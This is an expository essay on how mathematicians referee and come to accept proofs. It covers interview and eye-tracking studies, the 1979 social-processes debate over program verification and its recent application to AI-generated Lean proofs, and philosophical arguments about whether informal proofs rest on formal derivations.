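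Examples are another common tool. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at an American research university, and all nine said that examples make them more confident in a proof. One of them takes notes in two columns when he is badly confused, putting the general proof in one and a special case in the other.

These shortcuts save work, but each can miss certain errors:

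| What the referee does | Why it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the step where earlier attempts failed | A new proof must do something new there | Errors in the routine parts |
| Compares the result and methods with what is known | A result that is too strong, or a method that is too weak, points to a mistake | False claims that look reasonable |
| Tests a step on examples | One counterexample refutes it | Failures in cases nobody tried |
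| Reads closely where the level of detail suddenly drops | The author may have been careless there | Errors that the author wrote out in full |
| Relies on the author's record | Careful authors probably make fewer mistakes | Mistakes by careful authors |

Weber and Mejia-Ramos explain why judging an argument as a whole could be more reliable than it seems. Small doubts accumulate when a reader checks line by line. A reader who is 99 percent sure of each of a hundred steps, with independent doubts, should be only 37 percent sure that all of them are right. One of the nine mathematicians does not always check each step, even as a referee, reasoning that if the main idea works, the details probably will too. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that many mathematicians judge proofs this way, and that this is why journals can print many flawed proofs but few false theorems. The false results that Bergman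 found suggest that this method worked less well in ring theory.

The shortcuts mostly test whether a result is believable, so they can miss a wrong proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's or Dehn's. One editor described a particularly difficult kind of paper to Greiffenhagen. A very good mathematician tries to prove something everyone believes, using hard technical work, and the proof fails in a deep and subtle way. Neither the author's name nor the result would make a referee suspicious.

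Referees can consider the author's record because most mathematics journals tell them who wrote the paper. (The American Mathematical Society began withholding names at two of its journals in 2022.) Editors defended considering the author's record as a way to save referees' time. One said the process would break down if every paper had to meet the standard referees apply to a new PhD. An editor in Geist and colleagues' survey said that almost nothing needs checking when, for example, the author is well known, but that good results from someone less known need a full check. But referees look harder when authors leave their usual field, and some authors have a reputation for mistakes.

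Referees may also skip the computer programs that a paper relies on. Hanselman and his colleagues reviewed such programs for two series of mathematics conferences, as he reports in *Guidelines for Writing and Reviewing Software in Computer Algebra* (2025). Of 75 pieces of software, they could obtain 67 and install 59, but only 30 ran without problems and gave results they judged correct. Most of the problems were minor. After review, 27 of the 39 pieces that came with accepted papers passed the same test. Selection probably explains part of this improvement, since better papers tend to have better code, but the reviewers saw improvements in 19 of the accepted pieces.

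### Gaps that referees accept and gaps that they question

A referee has to decide which of a proof's omissions are acceptable. The philosopher Don Fallis, as summarized by Geist and colleagues, distinguishes steps that an author worked out but omitted for brevity from "untraversed gaps", which the author never tried to verify directly. He notes that mathematicians sometimes accept even these. A referee usually can't tell from the text whether the author did the work, so in practice a gap is acceptable if the referee can see how to fill it or feels sure that somebody could.

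Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result, according to Greiffenhagen's interviewees. More often they get stuck. Some referees complain only that the author has left too much work to the reader, while one complains that the paper is too long because it repeats familiar methods. Others write that they cannot follow a step and do not know how serious the problem is. The problem may be with the referee. One wrote in a second report that the proof now seemed straightforward and wondered what the earlier objection had been.

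Often the author can fill a gap with a few more lines. Sometimes filling it forces changes elsewhere, which then need checking too. After two or three rounds a referee may lose patience, and one editor's rule was to reject a paper after the third failed attempt. Some authors find they cannot fill the gap and withdraw the paper.

Sometimes nobody can determine whether a proof is correct. One interviewee had worked for several weeks with a colleague on a paper that they both thought was wrong, without finding a mistake. Another editor asked several experts for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. The editor learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found an error. These cases resemble the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, but are smaller and private. They are hard to resolve because a referee who is simply unconvinced has nothing definite to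 show the author.

### Watching mathematicians read

All this comes from what mathematicians say about themselves. In 2008, Keith Weber instead had eight mathematicians think aloud while judging whether arguments were valid. One doubted a step, confirmed that it held for a single example, and then accepted the whole proof.

Four of the arguments were short number theory proofs from an earlier experiment by Annie and John Selden, in which eight undergraduates did no better than chance. The Seldens had claimed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about whether a proof is valid. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, report that Weber's eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of the four proofs. One dissented on a third proof and two on the fourth, so three of the 32 verdicts went against the majority, even though the proofs were simple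 enough for undergraduates.

Two readers can disagree about whether to pass a proof without either having overlooked an error. Both may notice the same unstated step, and one may supply the reason and pass the proof while the other calls the step a gap. They then disagree about how much a proof has to say, even if they agree about the mathematics. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians vary substantially in how they evaluate deductive arguments.

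Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of research mathematicians and beginning undergraduates as they judged short proofs. Here too the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Alcock adds in an article for Oxford University Press (2016) that they did this particularly where the text left a justification implicit. This is good evidence that experts search for missing reasons, because it does not depend on their own descriptions of how they read.

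Eye movements fit less well with what mathematicians say about the order in which they read. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) followed up the nine interviews with a survey of 118 people in leading American mathematics departments. Ninety-two percent agreed that it is "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. But Inglis and Alcock found that readers typically did not look at the last lines of a proof until about halfway through their reading. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalyzed the recordings and concluded that mathematicians had often skimmed. Inglis and Alcock (2013) rejected that analysis in their reply, *Skimming*, but conceded that the proofs in their study were much shorter than those in research papers.

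Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore ran another study with real papers, reported in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*. They asked ten mathematicians each to choose a paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages and the sessions from 17 to 65 minutes. A reading counted as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the session, and none of the ten did this. Most read more or less from start to finish or went back over particular sections. One got little further than the first few pages because he had not understood the introduction.

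People who say that skimming is not uncommon may not skim every time, but even if each of the ten had a 50% chance of skimming, the chance that none of them would skim is only about one in a thousand. Inglis and Alcock mention another possible explanation, that the whole session was what mathematicians call a skim. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about the interviews with referees, because people who misdescribe the order in which they read may also misdescribe how they check.

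### From short proofs to long papers

The experiments can't test much of what referees say they do. A proof of a few lines has no later pages to skip to, and a reader can examine every step in a few minutes. In the study with full papers, Inglis and Alcock asked mathematicians to write a summary so that they would read for understanding instead of checking validity. The longest paper in that study had 53 pages, and nobody read for more than 65 minutes, whereas one of the referees whose reports Greiffenhagen collected had spent several months on a paper of the same length.

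It is therefore unclear how often referees of long papers disagree. A long paper has more steps to disagree about, but its author can answer the referees' questions, which nobody could do in the experiments.

Geist and colleagues used conference submissions to measure how much referees agree, because conferences usually assign several referees to each paper. Their statistic, kappa, is 0 if two referees agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. For two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences, it was between −0.04 and 0.29. But these referees were recommending whether to accept a paper, which depends on how interesting it is as well as whether it is correct. Many conference referees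 don't check proofs in detail, so two of them could agree about a paper without knowing whether it was correct.

The studies also do not establish what share of referees read every line. Nathanson believes, without offering a count, that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because the supposed referee reads the introduction and the results, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. The editors in Geist and colleagues' study were more favorable, guessing that about half of referees check well. Greiffenhagen reports that some of the 54 mathematicians who told Mejia-Ramos and Weber how they referee check every detail and others do not.

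### Whether later readers do the checking

Many editors would reply that refereeing is not meant to certify a proof. Greiffenhagen's interviewees expected it to add "a bit of certainty", improve the writing, and ensure that at least one person reads the paper carefully. They relied on later mathematicians to find the remaining mistakes by using a result in their own work or proving it another way. Authors often find these mistakes themselves. One interviewee, reading the printer's proofs of his own paper, noticed a serious error that the referee had missed. He withdrew the paper, and someone else proved the result two years later.

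This arrangement directs the most checking to the results that other mathematicians use most, where errors would do the most harm. Some mathematicians argue that refereeing is unnecessary, because people will study any paper that matters and find its mistakes, while mistakes in a paper nobody reads do no damage. But someone may read a neglected paper long after it is published. One editor told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student who was nearly finished when his adviser saw that his result had to be false. The student had checked his own calculations, but the mistake was in a published paper he had relied on.

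Later readers also check less than the reply assumes. All nine mathematicians in Weber and Mejia-Ramos's interviews said they read published proofs for ideas to use in their own research. Six said they sometimes check whether a proof is correct, though some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they don't read published proofs to check them, and one of these explained that he assumes a proof is correct if it is in a journal. In the larger survey, 72 percent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal has published it. So to some extent, referees and later readers rely on each other to find errors.

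Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, think the 72 percent may overstate this trust, because more than half of that survey's respondents had never refereed a paper. They questioned 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a leading research institute in Germany. Most had refereed at least three times. These mathematicians said they put more weight on their own step-by-step check than on journal publication when they assume that a theorem is valid. Full professors relied on journals less than postdocs did.

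Experienced referees also trusted journals much less than people who had never refereed did, but only seven people in the sample had never refereed. The strong support for step-by-step checking is weak evidence of how often people do it, since nearly everyone would accept a theorem after verifying every step of its proof. Only a minority rejected every other reason for accepting a theorem.

Several readers may nevertheless catch what one misses. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians who use a result without checking the proof themselves first want to hear that several experts have checked it. This makes sense because experts differ in background and in how they check. If one tests examples and another studies the hardest step, they are less likely to miss the same error than two people who read the same way. The benefit is smaller if all the readers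 skip the same plausible passage, as the people who studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars may have done.

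## Proof acceptance as a social process

Referees often check only part of a proof, and later readers often assume that the referees checked all of it. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) nevertheless argued that a theorem earns trust from its readers collectively, over many years, and that no mechanical check could replace those readers. Their paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, was a polemic against program verification, whose proponents wanted formal derivations showing that a computer program meets its specification, the description of what it should do.

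### A proof as a message

De Millo and colleagues write that a proof begins as a message, since a mathematician who has a new one runs into the hall and looks for someone to tell. If friends find it dull or unconvincing, the mathematician thinks again. Otherwise the mathematician circulates a draft and then sends the paper to a journal, where referees may reject it. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and ignore most of them.

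A theorem that attracts readers gains credibility from what they do with it. They restate the proof in their own terms and sometimes find new proofs. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of perfect squares, and more than fifty are now known. Other readers generalize the theorem or use it in larger proofs, where it may lead to a contradiction if it is false. When Paul Cohen introduced "forcing", a method for showing that the axioms of set theory leave certain questions open, hardly anyone understood it. It became convincing as others translated it into algebra, found new uses for it and taught it to graduate students.

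De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third group then reached the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its result. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. But careful reading had also failed to settle the question, because both proofs were full of calculations. Opinion shifted because two groups making unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to get the same wrong answer, and this evidence doesn't require anyone to understand the proofs.

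A program verification goes through none of these stages. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line derivation hours later. Nobody will explain it to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, because it is long but not deep. It may not apply to the same program with one line changed. A reader can only take it on faith or ignore it, so trust in it can't build gradually as it does for a theorem. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program, because real programs are so large and complicated that they contain mistakes.

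Their conclusion depends on the premise that a proof can earn trust only through reading and use. Their examples show only that these are important ways to earn it.

### How understanding passes between people

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, his 1994 reply to Jaffe and Quinn, William Thurston gave the fullest account of what readers get from a proof. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. He wrote that measuring progress in theorems is a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes him as saying, "What we are producing is human understanding."

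Thurston observed that two specialists can exchange an idea in minutes using sketches, gestures and mental pictures they already share. Explaining it to a wider audience may take an hour's talk, and reading a paper on it may take days. The author has to translate the idea into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate it back. Much of the knowledge in a field therefore exists mainly in the minds of the people working in it. He thought mathematics was reliable mostly because these people think critically about ideas, and less because they check formal arguments.

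He had seen this exchange break down. Early in his career he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense style. Within a few years people were leaving the field, although plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and students. His explanation of why people left is only one person's account, but it doesn't depend on anyone having doubted his theorems.

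The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin went further than Thurston in a 1977 logic textbook, where he wrote that an argument becomes a proof only through the social act of accepting it as one. Taken literally, this is a claim about what a proof is, whereas Thurston was describing how mathematicians come to believe and understand proofs, so someone can agree with Thurston and still reject Manin's claim.

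### Acceptance and validity

Leslie Lamport rejected any such view in one of the letters *Communications of the ACM* published as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that "a general election" cannot decide which. The philosopher James Fetzer made the same distinction in *Program verification* (1988). A community can accept an invalid argument or reject a valid one, so acceptance cannot make an argument valid.

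Mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years. Plemelj's wrong answer to Hilbert's 21st problem stood for 81 years, and several seminars studied a paper by Voevodsky without noticing its false lemma. De Millo and colleagues mention Kempe's failed proof, and reply that other mathematicians correct such errors, while formal logic does not. That was a fair description of mathematics in 1979. But Kempe's proof was already wrong while mathematicians accepted it, before Heawood found the error.

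Fetzer also criticized program verification. He argued that a derivation can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a physical machine. One can prove that a routine adds correctly if every instruction does what its description says, but not that the chip will never overheat. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, objected that verifiers had never promised the absolute guarantee he was attacking. His argument matters less for pure mathematics, because a theorem about primes is not about a machine. There, it applies only to the computer that runs the proof checker.

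Another letter in the 1979 collection, from W. D. Maurer, addressed the length of formal proofs. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate of 2,000 pages for a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures. Maurer pointed out that a formal proof can cite earlier theorems, just as an informal one does. He also calculated that a computer could check the 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica* in less than two hours, assuming 35 lines a page, 100,000 instructions a line and a million instructions a second.

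Maurer also denied that nobody ever runs to tell a colleague about a verification, because he had done it. He was a mile down the highway when he saw how to prove that a certain sorting program always stops, and he turned back. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, swaps neighbors that are out of order, and usually steps back after a swap. Suppose I is its position and U is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A step forward without a swap raises I by 1. A swap lowers U by 1 and changes I by 1 in either direction. In every case the whole number

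2U − I + 99

gets smaller. It is never negative while the program runs, because I is then at most 99, so the program must stop.

This is a good message in De Millo and colleagues' sense, but it is the informal idea behind the verification. Maurer agreed that nobody would read the full formal version. He expected people to trust a verifier as they trust a compiler, which turns a program into machine code that nobody reads.

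### What became of the predictions

Verifiers did eventually accept real programs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list verified hardware components, an optimizing compiler and parts of operating systems, as well as formal proofs of the four-color theorem and the prime number theorem. They also answer the demand for simple proofs by pointing out that, in any sufficiently rich logical system, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Some short theorems therefore have only enormous proofs, and requiring that people be able to read every proof would exclude those theorems.

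The prediction that programmers would not take up verification was more accurate. According to American Scientist's review of *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the dispute, programmers seldom try to prove large programs correct and mostly rely on testing and patching. MacKenzie traced much of the dispute to two standards of proof, the logician's formal derivation and the mathematician's rigorous argument. In a talk at Princeton, MacKenzie (2003) described new "cultures of proving" among people who work with automated provers. He also described the first lawsuit over what "proof" means, which concerned VIPER, a microprocessor designed for Britain's Ministry of Defence. A company that had licensed the chip disputed the claim that its design was mathematically proved, but went into liquidation before a court could rule.

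The 1979 paper still divides computer scientists. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited the paper with excellent observations but objected that it contrasted sensible engineers with only the most naive believers in verification. Lipton recounts in *a polemical overreach* (2019) that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of classics, a colleague wanted it left out for "polemical overreach", but Lewis kept it. Two years later, Lewis moderated an online debate on whether the paper's arguments had lasted. According to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), it was hardly a debate, because the speakers were DeMillo and Lipton, and they and Lewis all agreed that the arguments had lasted.

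### The argument applied to AI

Perlis died in 1990. In November 2026, a month after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton applied the old thesis to proofs by AI in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They made three objections, which they called specification, regress and utility.

The specification objection concerns statement fidelity, because an AI system may misunderstand a problem and give a flawless proof of something else. This is the objectors' strongest point, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains why more software won't remove it. A program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only after the question has been formalized, and someone must then judge whether that version is faithful.

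But judging the statement can take far less reading than checking the proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements were still hard to judge because they introduced 218 definitions of their own, but judging them didn't require reading the proofs. Years earlier, the formal proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture had already refuted another of DeMillo and Lipton's claims, their prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

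The regress objection is that whatever checks a proof must itself be checked. DeMillo and Lipton say that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI model that found it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. Trusting the model is in fact unnecessary, because the kernel checks whatever the model produces. The mathematician does have to trust the kernel, and people found faults in Lean's kernel in 2026. DeMillo and Lipton add that one false theorem in a shared library would allow a proof of any statement, since everything follows from a contradiction.

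That danger is real, but human readers don't end the regress either, because referees also miss serious errors, as Bergman's reviews showed. A kernel also has an advantage over a referee, because every proof it checks depends on the same few thousand lines of code. Many people can study those lines and try to break them, and they can rerun the old proofs after a repair. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979 still takes place, but people now mainly scrutinize the checker.

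In their utility objection, DeMillo and Lipton say that even with a correct statement and a perfect checker, an unreadable proof has effectively zero utility if a graduate student can't get a new idea from it. This overlooks that people can stop looking for a counterexample and build on a theorem they don't understand, as Kontorovich did with AlphaProof's barely readable proof. The 1979 paper itself counted such use as a reason to believe a theorem, and it defended programmers who relied on the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm for years before anyone could prove why it worked so well.

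### Is an unread proof a proof?

DeMillo and Lipton's boldest claim is that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". If the function of a proof is to teach, this is true but shows little, because a human-written paper that nobody reads fails in the same way. If its function is to establish that a theorem is true, the claim is open to Lamport's and Fetzer's objection. Also, if acceptance made an argument a proof, the argument could not be right or wrong before the referee's verdict, so the referee would have nothing to find out. DeMillo and Lipton themselves retreat near the end of their paper, where they list machine checks among several "grounds for rational inference".

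The descriptive claim, that mathematicians accept proofs through a social process, has much better support. Mathematicians accepted Perelman's proof through accounts that six people wrote, and group theorists relied on the classification of finite simple groups for about twenty years before its proof was complete. Machine checking is consistent with this claim, since mathematicians also had to decide whether to trust proof assistants.

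People can also absorb a proof that a machine found. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi report that five mathematicians published a short version of the proof for human readers the same day and connected its main ideas to earlier work.

People who favor machine checking concede that it does not replace understanding. Asperti and colleagues want the computer to certify that a theorem is true while people explain why, and they deny that passing the check alone makes a proof a scientific contribution. Kallel and El Louadi consider mechanical checking a success, but point out that a person who checks a proof line by line also learns its technique and notices if the statement makes no sense. Readers lose both benefits when a machine does the checking. Collas calls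 correctness the easier half of the work and says that the other half, which includes repairing and teaching a proof, takes years.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI developers choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. This would show whether anybody understands the proof, but it would be a poor test of correctness. A valid proof could fail for lack of a good speaker, and Voevodsky could have presented his false lemma with complete conviction.

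## Whether informal proofs are correct because formal derivations stand behind them

Mathematicians can accept a proof that is wrong, so correctness must be something other than acceptance. Many mathematicians and philosophers hold the "standard view" that an informal proof is correct if and only if routine steps would turn it into a formal derivation. On this view, checking a proof means judging whether those steps would succeed, though hardly anyone carries them out.

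The best-known statement of this view comes from the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who wrote in 1986 that a proof in practice is "a sketch, in sufficient detail to make possible a routine translation" into a formal one. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) traces the idea to Mac Lane's 1934 dissertation, which listed twenty or twenty-five stock moves, such as "substitute the definitions", and described how to expand each into elementary logical steps. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics from set theory, then spread the view through their textbooks.

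### A step that proves only one case

Proofs often contain the phrase "without loss of generality", which announces that the author will prove one case and leave out the others because they are the same. Here is a small example. For any two real numbers a and b,

(a + b + |a − b|)/2 = the larger of a and b.

> Without loss of generality, a ≥ b. Then |a − b| = a − b, so the left side is (a + b + a − b)/2 = a, which is the larger.

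The proof omits the case b > a. Burgess and De Toffoli (2022), in *What Is Mathematical Rigor?*, explain such steps as arguments from symmetry, in which swapping the two letters turns a proof of one case into a proof of the other. That works here because a + b, |a − b| and the larger of a and b stay the same when a and b are swapped.

An argument in almost the same words seems to prove the false claim that the left side always equals a. The calculation for a ≥ b is identical, but if a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 2. The opening phrase, though harmless in the first argument, makes this one invalid because switching the letters changes the claim "equals a".

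A defender of the standard view would write out the missing case. If b ≥ a, the calculation with the letters switched gives b, which completes the derivation of the true theorem. The false one requires a, so its derivation can't be completed. An opponent would say that no reader does this. Readers see that the formula treats a and b alike, and this makes the step a good one. Both sides accept the same argument as correct but disagree about why it is.

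### How a reader could judge that a derivation exists

The philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed in 2004 that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation without abbreviating it. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) reports that, in his view, this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. The proposal leaves open how a text can reliably indicate a derivation that its readers could not produce themselves.

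Hamami answers with an account of mathematical training in which students start with a few axioms and rules of logic, and may use anything they prove as a single step in later proofs. For example, a student who has proved that n is even if n² is even can use that result as one step in the proof that √2 is irrational. To check a proof, a reader fills its gaps until every step matches a rule learned in this way.

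The translation into a derivation then fills the gaps as the reader did, replaces each learned rule with the argument that first established it, and finally rewrites the remaining basic steps in a formal system. If the reader judged correctly, all three stages must succeed.

Critics object that formalizing a proof is often hard and takes ingenuity. Hamami replies that "routine" means mechanical, not easy. According to Nesterov, John von Neumann also assumed that mechanical work would be easy. He expected programming to be low-skilled work because turning instructions into machine code was purely mechanical, but it became a highly skilled profession.

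Hamami's first stage also looks less mechanical than the other two. He describes filling a gap as a search for a proof, and he allows only searches that draw on common knowledge and finish in a reasonable time. Checking therefore always includes some discovery, and a proof with a gap that would take days to fill is not yet rigorous. It is doubtful that a fixed procedure describes how people make these small discoveries. *Rigor and formalization* (2024) objects that the account depends on controversial claims about knowledge and the mind.

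Hamami concedes that whether mathematicians judge proofs this way is an empirical question. Referees' accounts of their work suggest that many do so only for the steps that worry them.

Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts the standard view that informal proofs are correct because formal derivations stand behind them, but thinks it has a serious problem. Even a simple theorem of number theory can take thousands of steps to derive from the axioms of set theory, and one wrong step invalidates the derivation. A small chance of misjudging each step already matters over a hundred steps and becomes overwhelming over thousands. An informal proof gives the reader less information than a derivation, which ought to make it even harder to judge reliably.

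Avigad answers that mathematicians write in ways that make mistakes less likely and easier to see. One way is to reuse a familiar argument. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order, and a similar theorem holds for the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The usual proof for whole numbers relies on division with a remainder smaller than the divisor. A reader who knows this proof can concentrate on checking whether the Gaussian integers also allow such a division, with "smaller" now meaning closer to zero in the plane. The Gaussian integers do, and most of the rest of the proof carries over.

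Another habit is to state lemmas as generally as possible. This gives readers more chances to find a counterexample, though a stronger claim is also more likely to be false. Mathematicians also like to have several routes to a result. If three routes each have an independent 25 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

That figure is optimistic when the routes share an assumption. These habits would also help readers whatever makes a proof correct, so they explain how people can be reliable but are not evidence that people are reliably judging whether a formal derivation exists.

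### Methods and meaning

Yehuda Rav, whose 1999 essay started much of the modern debate, asked readers to imagine an oracle that could tell them whether any mathematical statement is true. As Weatherall and Wolfson summarize his argument, the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, even though it would seem to fulfill the formalist's dream, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The symmetry argument is a modest example. Three numbers can come in six orders, and a proof that treats them alike needs to consider only one. A derivation that checks all six proves the same theorem but hides an idea that readers could use elsewhere.

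Defenders of the standard view can grant all this, because they are explaining what makes a proof correct, and a correct proof may or may not have other virtues.

Rav also argues that formalizing a proof removes what readers rely on to judge whether it is correct. Mathematicians usually state that one claim follows from another without explaining why, and readers work out the reason from what the terms mean. Formalization replaces talk about groups or surfaces with rules for manipulating symbols. Avigad agrees that readers rely on knowing what the terms mean, but says that appealing to "meaning" does not explain what separates a correct proof from an incorrect one. He adds that if derivations had nothing to do with correctness, it would be a mystery why proofs can nearly always be formalized when somebody tries.

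### Too many derivations

One informal proof can lead to many derivations. For the example above, one derivation repeats the calculation with the letters switched, while another proves a general lemma about symmetric statements and applies it once. Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, argues that this undermines the claim that a derivation makes the proof correct, since nothing determines which derivation is responsible. He also asks what prevents a proof from matching one correct derivation and one incorrect one.

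Hamami replies that the relevant derivations are those that routine translation produces, and that they are all correct if the informal proof is rigorous. Avigad counts having many derivations as an advantage, because if one route from the proof to a derivation fails, another may still work.

Some of the choices don't matter to the proof. Set theorists can define the number 2 as {{∅}} or as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and nothing in ordinary arithmetic favors either. Burgess and De Toffoli point out that the problem disappears if a formalization may start from accepted facts about numbers instead of the axioms of set theory.

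These replies work if the standard view claims only that a correct proof has at least one suitable derivation. They give less support to Azzouni's stronger idea that derivations explain why mathematicians agree. If two readers fill the gap in different ways, their judgments correspond to different derivations, so their agreement must come from something the derivations share. In the example, both derivations rely on the symmetry of the formula, which both readers could see before anyone wrote a derivation.

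### Steps that depend on their subject

Larvor (2012), in *How to think about informal proofs*, argues that informal proofs depend on their subject matter as well as their logical form, and that some of their steps act on things other than statements. Knot theorists, for example, draw a knot as a curve that crosses over and under itself, then change the drawing with Reidemeister moves, such as sliding one strand across another. *Rigor in Context* points out that knot theorists can judge whether such a move is correct without translating it into another language.

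Hamami replies that a learned rule may apply to only one subject. The rule that a number greater than 1 cannot divide both n and n + 1 is about whole numbers, and it still has a derivation. A similar reply works for the moves. Once someone has proved, in words and symbols, that they never change the knot, each move is an application of that theorem. Burgess and De Toffoli describe an intermediate position, which De Toffoli favors. On this view, reasoning with diagrams can be converted into formal steps, but the diagrams themselves need not correspond to any statement in the derivation. The derivation then reaches the same conclusion without the diagrams the knot theorist looked at.

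Larvor also sees a regress. The claim that a derivation exists is itself mathematical, so if an informal proof is really an argument for that claim, the argument seems to need another derivation to make it correct, and so on. Hamami avoids this by reversing the order. Readers check the steps in the ordinary way, and if they do so correctly, it follows that a derivation exists. But this also means that the derivation plays no part in the reader's judgment.

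### Good reasons and flawed proofs

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles announced in June 1993 had a gap that he and Katz had missed despite their care, so no formal derivation matched it. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) uses the case to argue that requiring a correct proof sets the bar for justified belief too high. De Toffoli calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof". Most simil-proofs are proofs and some are not, but either kind can justify a mathematician's belief in a theorem.

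The argument must also be shareable, meaning that people with the right training could grasp it from a written or spoken presentation. Others can then find its mistakes. Shareability resembles the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's requirement of transferability, which is that an expert could become convinced by considering the steps alone. But the author may be the only person with the right training, and De Toffoli mentions Mochizuki's argument as a possible case. Shareability is therefore hard to test, because readers who don't understand an argument may just lack the training.

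A supporter of the standard view can accept De Toffoli's account, because it concerns when people have good reason to believe a theorem, not when a proof is correct. Wiles had good reason to believe his theorem in June 1993, but he had a correct proof only after September 1994. A referee's favorable report is therefore evidence that an argument is a simil-proof, and stronger evidence that it is a proof requires more scrutiny.

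### What a formalization proves about the original proof

People have formalized many difficult theorems, and Avigad observes that those who start such a project rarely doubt that it can be done, only how to do it and how long it will take. This is good evidence that derivations exist for the theorems mathematicians accept. It is weaker evidence that the informal proofs are correct, since a derivation can prove the same theorem by a different argument. For example, Kempe's argument for the four-color theorem is wrong even though the theorem has a formal proof.

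*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a thin version of the standard view from a thick one. The thin version is only the claim that a correct proof's theorem has some derivation, so it doesn't distinguish a good proof of a true theorem from a bad one. The thick version requires a derivation that corresponds to the particular proof. The derivation's final statement must adequately represent the theorem, and each informal step must match one or more formal steps and depend on the same earlier results.

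Judging whether a derivation tracks a proof can be hard even when the proof is short. DeDeo and Duede give a "proof" that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", which is a contradiction because M is larger than N. DeDeo and Duede call the inference that M is prime an error, and it is one without the assumption that N is the largest prime. For example, when N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. But the proof makes that assumption, so the inference is better described as a gap, and a formal derivation could include the step. If M were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than N, and no such number divides M.

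Formalizers also change proofs on purpose. In *Formalizing the proof of an intermediate-level algebra theorem*, Chambert-Loir (2023) set out to prove in Lean that the alternating groups on five or more objects are simple. He found that some textbook proofs relied on case divisions and "mental reasonings" that were familiar but awkward to specify, so he formalized a more systematic proof instead. His work supports the theorem but does not test the proofs that most students learn.

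When people do follow a proof closely, the formalization contains evidence of it. DeDeo and Duede count at least 910 named statements in one formalization of a paper that has 17, and a reader can compare many of these intermediate claims with the original argument. A reader can also ask whether a step in the proof led the formalizer to write a particular piece of code, or whether the code clarifies the proof. These comparisons are not deductions, so even after a kernel has accepted a derivation, it takes human judgment to decide whether the derivation vindicates a particular informal proof.

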